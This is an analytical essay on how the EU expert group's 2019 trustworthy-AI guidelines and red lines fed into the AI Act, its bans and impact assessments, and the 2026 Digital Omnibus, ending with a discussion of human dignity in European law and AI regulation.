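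Questions about measurement also let respondents choose which measure to report. In the draft, the group asked which definitions of fairness applied to a system and how the developers measured each one. The employer in the hiring example could answer both questions fully and honestly by choosing error rates and reporting 80% for both men and women, without mentioning the impact ratio of 0.70.

A "no" is often more useful than a "yes", and the guidelines advise organisations to pay particular attention to questions they cannot easily answer. In an example from Inside Privacy, a company whose development team is not diverse should involve other people from inside or outside the company. The list can help a conscientious team find what it has forgotten, but it cannot do much about a team that prefers not to know, because organisations assess themselves. They may also use the parts they consider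 relevant or add others "as they see fit", according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020).

The group had warned in the draft that trustworthy AI was "not about ticking boxes". The European Commission nevertheless advertises the finished tool as "an accessible and dynamic checklist" on its web page, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

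### How organisations tried out the list

The members had wanted to test their questions before publication on four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and police profiling. The final guidelines would have included a version of the list for each use. There was no time, so the group persuaded the Commission to run a pilot after publication instead.

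The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations could fill in a survey, give an in-depth interview or post their experiences on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Because the pilot was voluntary, the organisations that took part were probably more interested in ethics than most.

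The European Commission's page on the guidelines lists the channels for feedback but none of the participants' criticisms. The earlier consultation is better documented. Several commenters had asked the group to take more account of context, since software that recommends songs raises different problems from software that recommends a medical treatment. Smuha expected the pilot to produce a more tailored list. Under ALTAI, each organisation is instead supposed to tailor the list to its own sector.

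### How the red lines became "critical concerns"

In this debate, a red line is a use of AI that nobody may pursue, whatever its benefits. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define some. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl gave the same account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, as the main advocate of the removal. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

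These are the recollections of two members who lost the argument, but the published texts support part of their account. They also show that some of the softening happened before the December draft, where the section already has the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and a notice that the members disagreed about how serious the concerns were. The public versions alone therefore do not show the change of name.

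Some firmer wording remained in the draft. In a passage on citizens' rights, the group wrote that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". Five pages later, under critical concerns, it wrote only that large-scale scoring endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when disproportionate or without a clear and legitimate purpose, and it asked developers to provide a way to opt out. The draft also stated that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and declared support for the European Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons.

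The final guidelines still cover all four subjects: the identification and tracking of individuals, covert AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the group called for a proportionate approach to them and a careful ethical and legal assessment. An organisation that wants to score citizens therefore has to assess its plans more carefully, but the guidelines do not prohibit scoring.

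The guidelines do contain one general limit. In his slides, three weeks before publication, Metzinger noted that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" but that there could be situations without any acceptable trade-off. Under the resulting passage, which Smuha quotes, some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development and use of a system "should not proceed in that form". This is stronger than the critics' accounts suggest. Still, it does not identify forbidden practices in advance, as a red line would, and the developer must first conclude that its own project has no acceptable version.

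The draft had a fifth, long-term concern about artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The final text keeps only a footnote recording that some members regard these as possible risks and many others consider them unrealistic.

Industry pressure does not explain this deletion. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. Smuha writes that the members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting, and that they did not split along the lines of business, universities and civil society. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Haggstrom shares Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on proposed text that the group did not use.

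In a newspaper article excerpted at length in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. He liked their foundation in European rights, but thought they had lost their substance on long-term risks and concrete applications. He thought that realistically only the next Commission could now draw red lines.

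### The case for the compromise

Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission but wrote in her own name, defends the procedure and the result. The group had to adopt its texts by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have published a dissenting opinion instead of signing, but none did.

Under consensus, however, a faction that cannot impose its own wording may still be able to block someone else's. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but supporters of red lines could hardly count on winning one when industry held half the seats. The signatures are also weak evidence of agreement, since Metzinger signed and the guidelines state on their first page that members do not necessarily agree with every sentence.

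Smuha's point about the mandate is more convincing. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make binding rules, so people who wanted a law were complaining to the wrong body. EU laws on data protection, discrimination and product liability continued to apply in the meantime. She also insists that the guidelines were only half of the group's work and that critics should read them together with the policy recommendations.

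### The recommendations of June 2019

Little suggested that the second document would be tougher. Klöver and Fanta report that Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides over the red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals. Preliminary talks had been heated, and DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. The group had also suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time.

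Yet the recommendations, published on 26 June 2019, called for new legal safeguards. Smuha describes them in her 2025 chapter. The group wanted rules to depend on the level of risk, lawmakers to consider risks to society as well as to individuals, and public bodies to be required to follow the ethics guidelines. It was more cautious about private companies and asked the Commission only to consider requiring them to assess their systems (including the effect on fundamental rights), consult the people concerned, keep systems traceable and open to audit, accept oversight before use, and provide effective redress.

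For applications with "unacceptable" risks or a threat of substantial harm, the group recommended a precautionary approach, which generally means acting against a serious danger before it is conclusively proven. The members also wanted the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" from the guidelines. The practices that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out were therefore under discussion again within three months, this time in advice to lawmakers. It is unclear why industry's representatives accepted this, but it may have helped that "explore" and "consider" committed nobody to a particular rule.

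The recommendations received far less attention than the guidelines. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI. Smuha thinks we will never know whether the group's advice influenced her promise.

### What the White Paper took up

The White Paper of 19 February 2020 was the first test of whether the Commission would follow that advice. It kept the idea of trustworthy AI and the principle that obligations should depend on risk. It modelled the proposed legal obligations for high-risk systems on the group's seven requirements, which had been written for voluntary use. It also proposed checking such systems before sale, which resembles the oversight before use that the group had recommended.

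Providers would carry out the checks, though, as under existing rules for toys and radio equipment. Smuha adds that the Commission largely overlooked the group's advice on fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and ignored the precautionary approach, which did not fit a scheme with only two classes of system.

In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, assessed the White Paper two months after its publication. They considered the checks before sale its strongest proposal and welcomed its attention to the climate and to risks to mental safety. They objected mainly to the division into high-risk and low-risk sectors, arguing that an application can move between sectors and that a product first classed as low-risk may prove harmful only years later. They also noted that autonomous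 weapons had been dropped. They suspected the arms industry was involved but offered no evidence. The group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, had not been taken up either.

The two philosophers were just as annoyed about how it had happened. The Commission had not asked the group for direct input or waited for its final results, and members learned about the White Paper from the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 had been a "fig leaf". The phrase is too harsh for the seven requirements, which shaped the later law, but it fits the treatment of the pilot rather well. In 2019, Smuha had hoped that the Commission would use the participating organisations' experience to make better policy. But when the group published its revised checklist in July 2020, the Commission had already been consulting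 the public for months on its plans for a law.

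## What the AI Act kept, demoted and left out

After its consultation, the Commission proposed a law in April 2021 that turned most of the expert group's requirements into conditions for selling high-risk systems. Four article headings in the final law still resemble the 2019 list: data governance (Article 10), transparency (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14) and robustness (Article 15). The group had written for everyone who builds or uses AI, but these articles cover only high-risk systems. Most of the duties in the table are therefore narrower than the requirements they came from, and those for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

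| Requirement of 2019 | Main provisions in the AI Act | Whom they bind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Duty |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Duty, with technical detail delegated to standards bodies |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Duty for data quality; privacy stays with data protection law |
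| Transparency | Articles 13, 50 and 53 | Providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models; providers and deployers of chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems | Duty |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 10 and 16; Article 95 for diverse teams | Providers of high-risk systems; nobody for diverse teams | Duty for bias and accessibility; the rest demoted |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95; Article 40 and Annex XI for energy | Mostly nobody; providers of general-purpose models for one energy figure | Demoted, partly delegated |
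| Accountability | Articles 17, 27, 85 and 86 | Providers of high-risk systems and some deployers | Duty, narrowed |

Lawmakers deleted none of the seven, but they split some. Under Article 10, the provider of a hiring tool must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and try to correct them. The article does not specify whether to compare selection rates or error rates, so both verdicts on the employer with 300 applicants are still possible. The expert group had put diverse development teams under the same heading as non-discrimination, but the Act mentions them only as a suggested topic for voluntary codes.

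Accountability also lost part of its content. The group had included redress for people harmed by an AI system. Under the Act, they can complain to the market surveillance authority and, in many high-risk cases, ask the deployer to explain a decision, but they have to rely on other laws for compensation.

### From Article 4a to Recital 27

On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted amendments that would have applied general principles to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. A new Article 4a would have required everyone covered by the law to "make their best efforts" to follow six principles when developing or using AI (European Parliament, 2023). The six principles were the expert group's seven requirements without accountability. A company that recommends songs has hardly any duties under the final Act, but under Article 4a it would have had to try to make its software controllable, fair and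 environmentally friendly.

It is less clear what would have happened to a company that did not try. Under the second paragraph of Article 4a, providers and deployers of high-risk systems would satisfy the principles by meeting the law's ordinary requirements. Other companies could apply them through transparency rules, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". If an inspector had cited the first paragraph to accuse the music company of making no effort, the company could have cited the second in its defence.

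The third paragraph was more practical. It required the Commission to include the principles in its requests to the standards bodies. Those bodies would then have had to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives" when drafting standards for high-risk systems. The people who work out the technical detail would therefore have had an instruction to follow, even if no inspector had ever enforced the first paragraph.

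The final Act has no such article. The negotiators put the principles in the preamble instead. *Recital 27*, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reproduces the passage.

| | Parliament's Article 4a, 2023 | Recital 27, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Article | Recital, which calls the principles "non-binding" |
| Principles | Six, each with a definition | Seven names, six definitions |
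| Companies | "shall make their best efforts" | Encouragement to consider the principles "as appropriate" |
| Human oversight | AI systems "shall be developed and used as a tool that serves people" | AI systems "are developed and used as a tool that serves people" |
| Standards bodies | Must take the principles into account | The same encouragement as companies |

The recital's definitions follow Parliament's almost word for word, except that "shall be" has become "are". The recital names accountability as the seventh principle but, like Parliament's text, never explains it. The negotiators apparently kept Parliament's text but changed the verbs that made it an instruction.

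Moving the general principles from an article to a recital was a demotion compared with Parliament's position. The recital was still a small gain over the Commission's proposal, which had no article on general principles, because a court can use it to interpret an unclear article. The demotion also removed less than it suggests, because Parliament had already taken back much of its article's first paragraph in the second. The third paragraph was the main part that companies and standards bodies escaped.

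### The energy duties that Parliament wanted

Sustainability was one of the six principles, but Parliament did not leave it at that. The same set of amendments included environmental duties that an inspector could have checked:

- High-risk systems would have had to record their energy consumption and make it possible to measure or calculate their use of resources over their whole life.
- Their providers would have had to document how much energy development had taken and how much they expected use to take.
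- Providers of foundation models, the large models that the final law calls general-purpose, would have had to use standards to cut energy use and waste, once such standards existed. They would also have had to build in ways to measure consumption.
- Providers would have had to include the environment in their risk management, and deployers in their impact assessments.
- The Commission would have had to explain how to calculate a carbon footprint and report regularly on the law's environmental effects.

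In van de Poel's terms, Parliament had worked down from the value to the measurement. It had set no maximum, so a wasteful system could still have been legal. But a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems could have asked both providers for figures they were obliged to have.

Very little of this became binding. Under Annex XI of the final Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's energy consumption or, if it is unknown, an estimate based on the computing resources used. The provider must show the figure to the authorities on request but need not publish it, and most open-source models are exempt. Providers of high-risk systems do not have to log energy consumption, but they must describe the computing resources they used in development, from which an expert could roughly estimate the energy used.

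Most of what remains falls under the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 95. These codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress, and may cover AI literacy, diverse teams and the protection of vulnerable people as well as environmental impact. A code could therefore set a stricter energy target than anything Parliament proposed, but the companies that use the most energy would have the least reason to sign it.

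The environment arguably has more protection than this. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text, Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Charter rights that the Act is meant to protect. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights, so a court might conclude that they must also consider the environment. However, Parliament proposed naming the environment in the article on risk management and the negotiators did not keep it there, which is evidence against that reading.

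Two narrower provisions do mention the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents", which include serious environmental harm. Article 46 lets an authority postpone a system's conformity assessment and allow it onto the market first, in exceptional cases where environmental protection requires it.

The demotion may not be final. The 2024 Act requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models and to consider whether binding measures are needed.

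The Act kept more of the social half of the requirement. Parliament wanted to add two uses to the high-risk list: systems meant to influence elections, and the software that the largest social media platforms use to recommend posts. The final Act includes only the first, although those platforms must assess their risks to society under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks to "society as a whole".

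These rules still start from a particular system and the damage it might do. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the law a "realpolitik compromise" between protecting rights and gaining the benefits of AI, and contrasts it with a broader approach based on whether AI is acceptable to society. A product check is poorly suited to judging this, because a provider can demonstrate that its exam-monitoring software is accurate and secure without anyone asking whether schools should monitor pupils this way.

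### A shorter list of deployers, and a shorter assessment

Parliament proposed the fundamental rights impact assessment, and the Commission's 2021 proposal contained nothing similar. Parliament's Article 29a would have required deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems to examine whom a system might affect, and how, before first using it. Only systems for critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and the electricity supply, would have been exempt.

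Under Parliament's version of this assessment, a deployer that could not produce a detailed plan to reduce the harms it had found would have had to keep the system out of use and notify the authority. Larger deployers would also have had to contact bodies such as equality agencies and consumer organisations, give them six weeks to respond, and involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible.

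The final duty covers far fewer deployers. According to SpringLex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), it applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set the price of life and health insurance. A private employer that screens applicants with the hiring software from the earlier example does not have to make the assessment, but a city government using the same software does, even though applicants face the same risk of a wrong rejection from either.

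The Charter of Fundamental Rights is addressed mainly to public authorities, which gave lawmakers a reason to begin with public bodies. That doesn't explain why they also included banks and insurers, and once private firms were on the list, employers were an obvious candidate.

The assessment also became easier to complete. Deployers describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and what they will do if the risks materialise. They then report the results to the authority using the AI Office's template questionnaire. The final text dropped the express duty not to use a system without a plan and the question about the environment. Consultation moved to a recital, under which deployers "could" involve the people affected.

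Public authorities must still enter a summary of their assessment in an EU database. But entries by police, migration and border authorities, which can detain or deport people, go into a section the public cannot see and do not include the summary.

### Red lines with exceptions

Two of the four "critical concerns" in the 2019 guidelines became bans in the AI Act. Article 5 prohibits certain kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition. The Act addresses covert AI through a disclosure duty, which generally requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine. It excludes autonomous weapons, along with all other military uses.

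The Commission's proposal contained only four bans. Parliament extended them and added more, which the negotiators then accepted in part.

| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions |
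| Predicting who will commit a crime | No ban | Ban, including predictions from past offences or location | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for a database | No ban | Ban | Ban |
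| Sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from their bodies | No ban | Ban, except for approved therapies | Ban for listed traits, with an exception for the police |

The ban on scoring is stronger than the Commission's proposal because it also covers private companies. It is weaker than the expert group's draft, which said that citizens should "never" be subject to systematic scoring by government. A score is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. An agency that scores people and treats them badly in the original context can therefore still argue that the treatment was justified and proportionate.

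The AI Act's exception for live facial recognition comes with detailed conditions. A member state must first pass a law that allows its use. The police then need a fundamental rights impact assessment, an entry in the EU database and permission from a judge or an independent authority. In urgent cases, they can request that permission up to 24 hours after they start. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. If that person is a suspect, the offence must be on a list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, one year more than in the Commission's proposal. These conditions are much more specific than the "proportionate approach" of the 2019 guidelines, but they regulate a practice that Parliament had voted to forbid.

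Rights groups had wanted the prohibition. In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a coalition judged the Act against its earlier call for lawmakers "bold enough to draw red lines" and for a law in which "human-centric" would be more than a buzzword. The final list of bans is, however, clearly longer than the list in the 2021 proposal, which over 120 rights and civil society groups had criticised, according to Pop in *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI*.

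The Digital Omnibus has since added bans on sexualised deepfakes and child abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

### Who won in the negotiations

*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024) uses process tracing to study how the protection of fundamental rights rose and fell between the proposal and the final text. Process tracing reconstructs the steps of a single case to find where the outcome changed and what changed it. The *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published the finished article in 2025.

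Palmiotto found that the trilogues were the decisive stage. Compromise was normal there, but Parliament strengthened the protection of fundamental rights overall. The Council, however, had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes this to national governments' reluctance to give up authority in areas they regard as central to the state.

Emotion recognition is a good test of this explanation because Parliament proposed a single ban for four settings, and the technology is equally doubtful in all of them. The final Act kept the ban for employers and schools but dropped it for police and border guards. The hidden database entries and the police exception for sorting people by sensitive traits fit the same pattern.

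A comparison of drafts can show that an exception returned, but not why, or what Parliament received for it. According to Social Europe's *The AI Act*, the last trilogue of 2023 dealt with 21 open issues in 36 hours, and it was unclear afterwards what the negotiators had traded. The Green European Journal reports that France, which wanted to use AI against crime and terrorism, put heavy pressure on Parliament to soften its limits on biometric systems. If so, the pressure had not worked by June 2023, when Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition without exceptions. The exceptions came back in the negotiations that followed, which supports Palmiotto's view that the matter was decided there.

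### What the Digital Omnibus changed in 2026

Bargaining over the AI Act continued after its adoption. The Digital Omnibus on AI is dated 8 July 2026, the date of signature listed on EUR-Lex. Other dates are also in circulation because Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It postponed the high-risk requirements and also rewrote a duty that already applied.

The central phrase of that duty, Article 4 on AI literacy, has now had three versions:

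- In Parliament's 2023 text, companies had to take measures "to ensure a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff.
- In the 2024 Act, they had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level".
- Since July 2026, they have had to take measures "to support the development" of it.

Parliament had also specified that staff should learn how AI systems work and what their risks and benefits are. It had defined a "sufficient" level as one that helps a company comply with the law. The 2024 Act left out both details, so companies could reasonably ask what "sufficient" meant. Lawmakers later removed the word instead of restoring the definition. They also required the Commission to publish practical examples, and both the Commission and the member states to support companies' efforts.

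The change matters least for high-risk systems, whose deployers will still have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. It matters more in an office where staff use a chatbot to draft letters to customers, because the Article 4 duty is one of the few that apply there.

The Commission proposed the revision in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals of the adopted law that standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. They add that a strict literacy duty did not suit every kind of company and was a particular burden for small ones. They also removed some of the Commission's powers to impose uniform rules, so that companies could adapt their procedures to their own organisation. These changes were not supposed to reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental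 rights.

The argument about delay is good, since a company can hardly demonstrate compliance to an authority that does not exist. The argument about literacy is weaker. According to the recital, literacy should be a "strategic priority" for companies whatever the law requires. But companies that already treat it as one would have had little trouble meeting the old duty, apart from the paperwork, so the change most benefits companies that do not treat literacy as a priority.

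Rights groups had the opposite complaint. After Parliament approved the original Act in March 2024, the civil liberties organisation Liberties and two partner groups were waiting for guidelines to clarify its "often vague requirements". The new Article 4 is clearer for companies because it makes plain that they need not guarantee a result, but it offers less protection to people who have to deal with a badly trained employee.

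The Omnibus also added a new Article 4a, which covers data for detecting bias and is unrelated to Parliament's general principles. Checking whether hiring software rejects members of an ethnic minority more often requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases. The new article extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models.

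This is a conflict between two of the seven requirements, fairness and privacy. The EU's data protection authorities, which delivered a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026, have an interest in this conflict because each additional company that holds such data is another place from which it can leak. The lawmakers allowed a company to use the data only if strictly necessary and if other data, including artificial data, would not do. The company must keep the data secure, may not pass it on, and must delete it after correcting the bias.

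Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. For everybody else, the new Article 4a is only a permission. An employer may now be able to collect the data that would reveal discrimination by its software, but the article's last sentence rules out "any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

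## Dignity: from constitutional principle to specific bans

The expert group started from human dignity when it turned rights into requirements, but it named none of the seven requirements after it, and the word appears in no article of the AI Act. Elsewhere in European law, dignity ranks above almost everything else. As di Carpegna Brivio (2026) recounts in *Human Dignity and Quantified Self*, Italy and Germany wrote it into their constitutions after the Second World War, most other European countries followed, and in 2000 the EU put it first in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 1 reads in full: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected."

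### Four meanings and one benefit claimant

Dignity can mean at least four things. It can mean that everyone has equal worth. It can mean that nobody may treat a person as a mere object to be used for someone else's purposes. This idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, and German lawyers call it the object formula. Dignity can also mean autonomy, the freedom to make decisions about one's own life. And it can mean social respect, which a person loses when others humiliate her.

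The four often agree, as they do that slavery violates dignity. But they can disagree about how a city should decide who receives a housing allowance. The city could let software decide alone, within minutes, by comparing each claimant with thousands of earlier ones, or it could have a caseworker interview every claimant and visit the home in doubtful cases.

| Meaning of dignity | Software alone | Caseworker |
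|---|---|---|
| Equal worth | Better, if the software applies one unbiased rule to everyone | Worse, if caseworkers favour people like themselves |
| Not a mere object | Worse, because the records of other people settle her case | Better, because she can describe her own situation |
| Autonomy | Worse, if she cannot find out the criteria and contest them | Better, unless the caseworker starts telling her how to live |
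| Social respect | Better, because no official asks who sleeps in her flat | Worse, if the questions are humiliating |

A city councillor could honestly defend either system in the name of dignity. Critics of automation usually stress the second row. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) concede that officials treated people as numbers long before machine learning. They argue that full automation differs because the system tends to consider no further information about the person or her circumstances. A city that accepts this has put efficiency ahead of recognizing the individual.

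Specialists use the term "status dignity" in nearly opposite senses. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, contrast it with the intrinsic dignity that all humans have. For them, status dignity depends on rank, manners or merit, so it differs from person to person. Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024), in *Digital Dignity*, follow the philosopher Pablo Gilabert and use it for people's equal basic worth. They use "condition dignity" for basic well-being. On their account, a claimant's condition dignity suffers if she misses out on an allowance because she has no internet access. If the state uses her data without her explicit consent to judge whether she is eligible, it diminishes her status dignity, even if she gets the money.

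### Two cases that dignity decided

A word with so many meanings might seem useless in court, but judges have rested important decisions on it.

In 1994 the authorities in Bonn banned a game at a "laserdrome" run by the company Omega. Players fired laser guns at sensors on each other's vests. Although nobody got hurt and everyone had chosen to play, Germany's Federal Administrative Court thought the game violated dignity, because acting out killings for fun encourages players to deny other people's claim to respect. It added that players cannot waive a principle of this rank for entertainment.

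Omega used equipment and a game concept from a British company, and it argued that the ban restricted the freedom to provide services across EU borders. The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Germany could insist on its own view of dignity when other member states allowed such games. In October 2004 the Court ruled that it could. The Court reasoned that respect for human dignity is a general principle of EU law, so protecting it is a legitimate ground for restricting trade in services, and member states do not have to share one conception of dignity. The restriction still had to be proportionate, and the Court found that it was, because Bonn had banned only the version of the game in which players shot at people.

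The second case concerned a 2005 German law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers intended to use it as a weapon against people and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in February 2006. It held that the constitution did not permit the federal parliament to authorise this use of military weapons, and that the provision violated the right to life in combination with human dignity. The court reasoned that the state would treat innocent passengers as objects by using their deaths as a means of saving people on the ground.

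The court held that the constitution protects a life regardless of how much of it remains, so it did not matter that the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway. It also held that boarding a plane does not mean consenting to be shot down. Shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board would not violate their dignity, because the state would be holding them responsible for their own choices rather than treating them as objects. The court never compared the number of passengers with the number of people on the ground.

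In both cases the judges had to choose a particular meaning of dignity. If dignity had meant only autonomy, Omega's customers could have kept playing their shooting game. The Court of Justice used dignity to justify restricting a freedom and then checked that the restriction was proportionate, while the German court used it to rule out any weighing of lives. In both cases the German judges could rely on a binding constitutional article, whereas a software company interpreting a preamble has no binding text of that kind.

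### Six mentions in the AI Act

Rueda and colleagues count six uses of the word "dignity" in the AI Act, none with a definition. All six are in recitals.

| Recital | What it concerns | Binding rule it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | The expert group's definition of human agency and oversight | None directly, since the principles are non-binding |
| 28 | Manipulative, exploitative and controlling uses of AI | The bans in Article 5 |
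| 31 | Social scoring | The ban on certain kinds of social scoring |
| 48 | Charter rights that matter when classifying systems | The high-risk category |
| 58 | Decisions about public benefits and services | The entry for benefits on the high-risk list |
| 80 | Access for people with disabilities | The accessibility duty of high-risk providers |

Removing the word "dignity" from all six recitals would not change the text of any article. A court interpreting an unclear ban can still use Recital 28 to show that the ban is meant to protect dignity. Recital 58 matters most to the housing claimant because it gives dignity as one reason for putting software that decides on public benefits on the high-risk list. But her protection will come from the list and the duties attached to it.

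Dignity also enters the articles indirectly, as a fundamental right under the Charter. Providers of high-risk systems therefore have to consider it in their risk management, and some deployers have to consider it in their impact assessments. The Act gives no indication of what a risk to dignity looks like or how to test for one.

The Act mentions dignity six times in 113 articles and 180 recitals, which hardly supports di Carpegna Brivio's claim that such references are "prevalent" throughout. Di Carpegna Brivio also claims that the Act now contains general limits on every AI system, whatever its risk level, but these supposed limits are the expert group's principles, which the lawmakers kept out of the articles.

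### What the bans actually test for

Recital 31 of the AI Act contains the most direct link between dignity and a ban. It states that social scoring may violate "the right to dignity and non-discrimination". The Commission repeats this link in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission thinks an inspector should proceed.

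The inspector would start by checking whether somebody has evaluated people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, rather than by looking for an affront to dignity. She would also check whether the resulting score leads to people being treated badly in an unrelated context, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate.

One of the Commission's examples is a welfare agency that estimates how likely people on a household allowance are to commit fraud. The agency breaks the law if it relies on data with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a claimant's social media activity or the nationality of their spouse, but it may use relevant, lawfully collected data. It could therefore still give every claimant a risk score derived from other people's behaviour, which troubles those who understand dignity through the object formula. The ban protects claimants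 from arbitrary scoring, so it is closer to an understanding of dignity as equal worth.

The link to dignity is even weaker for the ban on emotion recognition at work. Recital 44 justifies this ban by the doubtful science behind such systems, the danger of discrimination and the unequal power of employers and staff, but does not mention dignity. The Commission adds dignity in its guidelines, together with privacy and freedom of thought, but dignity does not explain the ban's limits. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices to find out whether they are angry, but not its employees' voices. Unequal power explains this distinction much better, because customers have as much dignity as employees but can hang up. The ban also covers only biometric data such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of her emails.

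### A treaty with dignity in an article

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, put dignity in a binding article of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The explanatory report gives some idea of what this means, stating that AI should not dehumanise people, undermine their agency or reduce them to data points.

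The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. Article 7 binds a government only after it has ratified the convention and the convention has entered into force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe.

Even then, the duty falls on states, which choose their own measures. A claimant could not use Article 7 to demand that a caseworker replace the software. The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting for them, so it would apply to the welfare office. For other private companies, a state may apply the convention's principles or address the risks another way. The convention also excludes national security. It names dignity but leaves states to work out specific requirements, unlike the AI Act, which sets precise bans that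 do not mention the word.

### Would the debate be better off without the word?

Rueda and twelve co-authors, including Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher from the expert group, think people should at least stop using "dignity" so loosely. They make several objections, some stronger than others.

In a constitution, calling dignity "inviolable" means that nobody may violate it, not that nobody can. This mostly resolves the puzzle of how AI could threaten dignity if every human being has it and no system can take it away. Rueda and colleagues sensibly suggest that violating a person's dignity means treating her as if she had none.

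Their more serious complaint is that dignity often stands in for a more specific value, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm. A 2024 United Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, links risks to dignity with practices ranging from nudging to AI-assisted targeting. Such a broad word can support opposite conclusions. Writers have used dignity to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly. They have also argued both that sex robots respect the dignity of disabled people who want a sexual life and that they offend the dignity of women. Because the word provokes strong feelings, it is useful in campaigns and can end a discussion before anyone has given a reason. Rueda and colleagues recommend using the most concrete argument available. In the welfare example, the council could respond to "the city refuses to explain its criteria" by explaining them, but it would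 not know what to fix if told only that "the software violates dignity".

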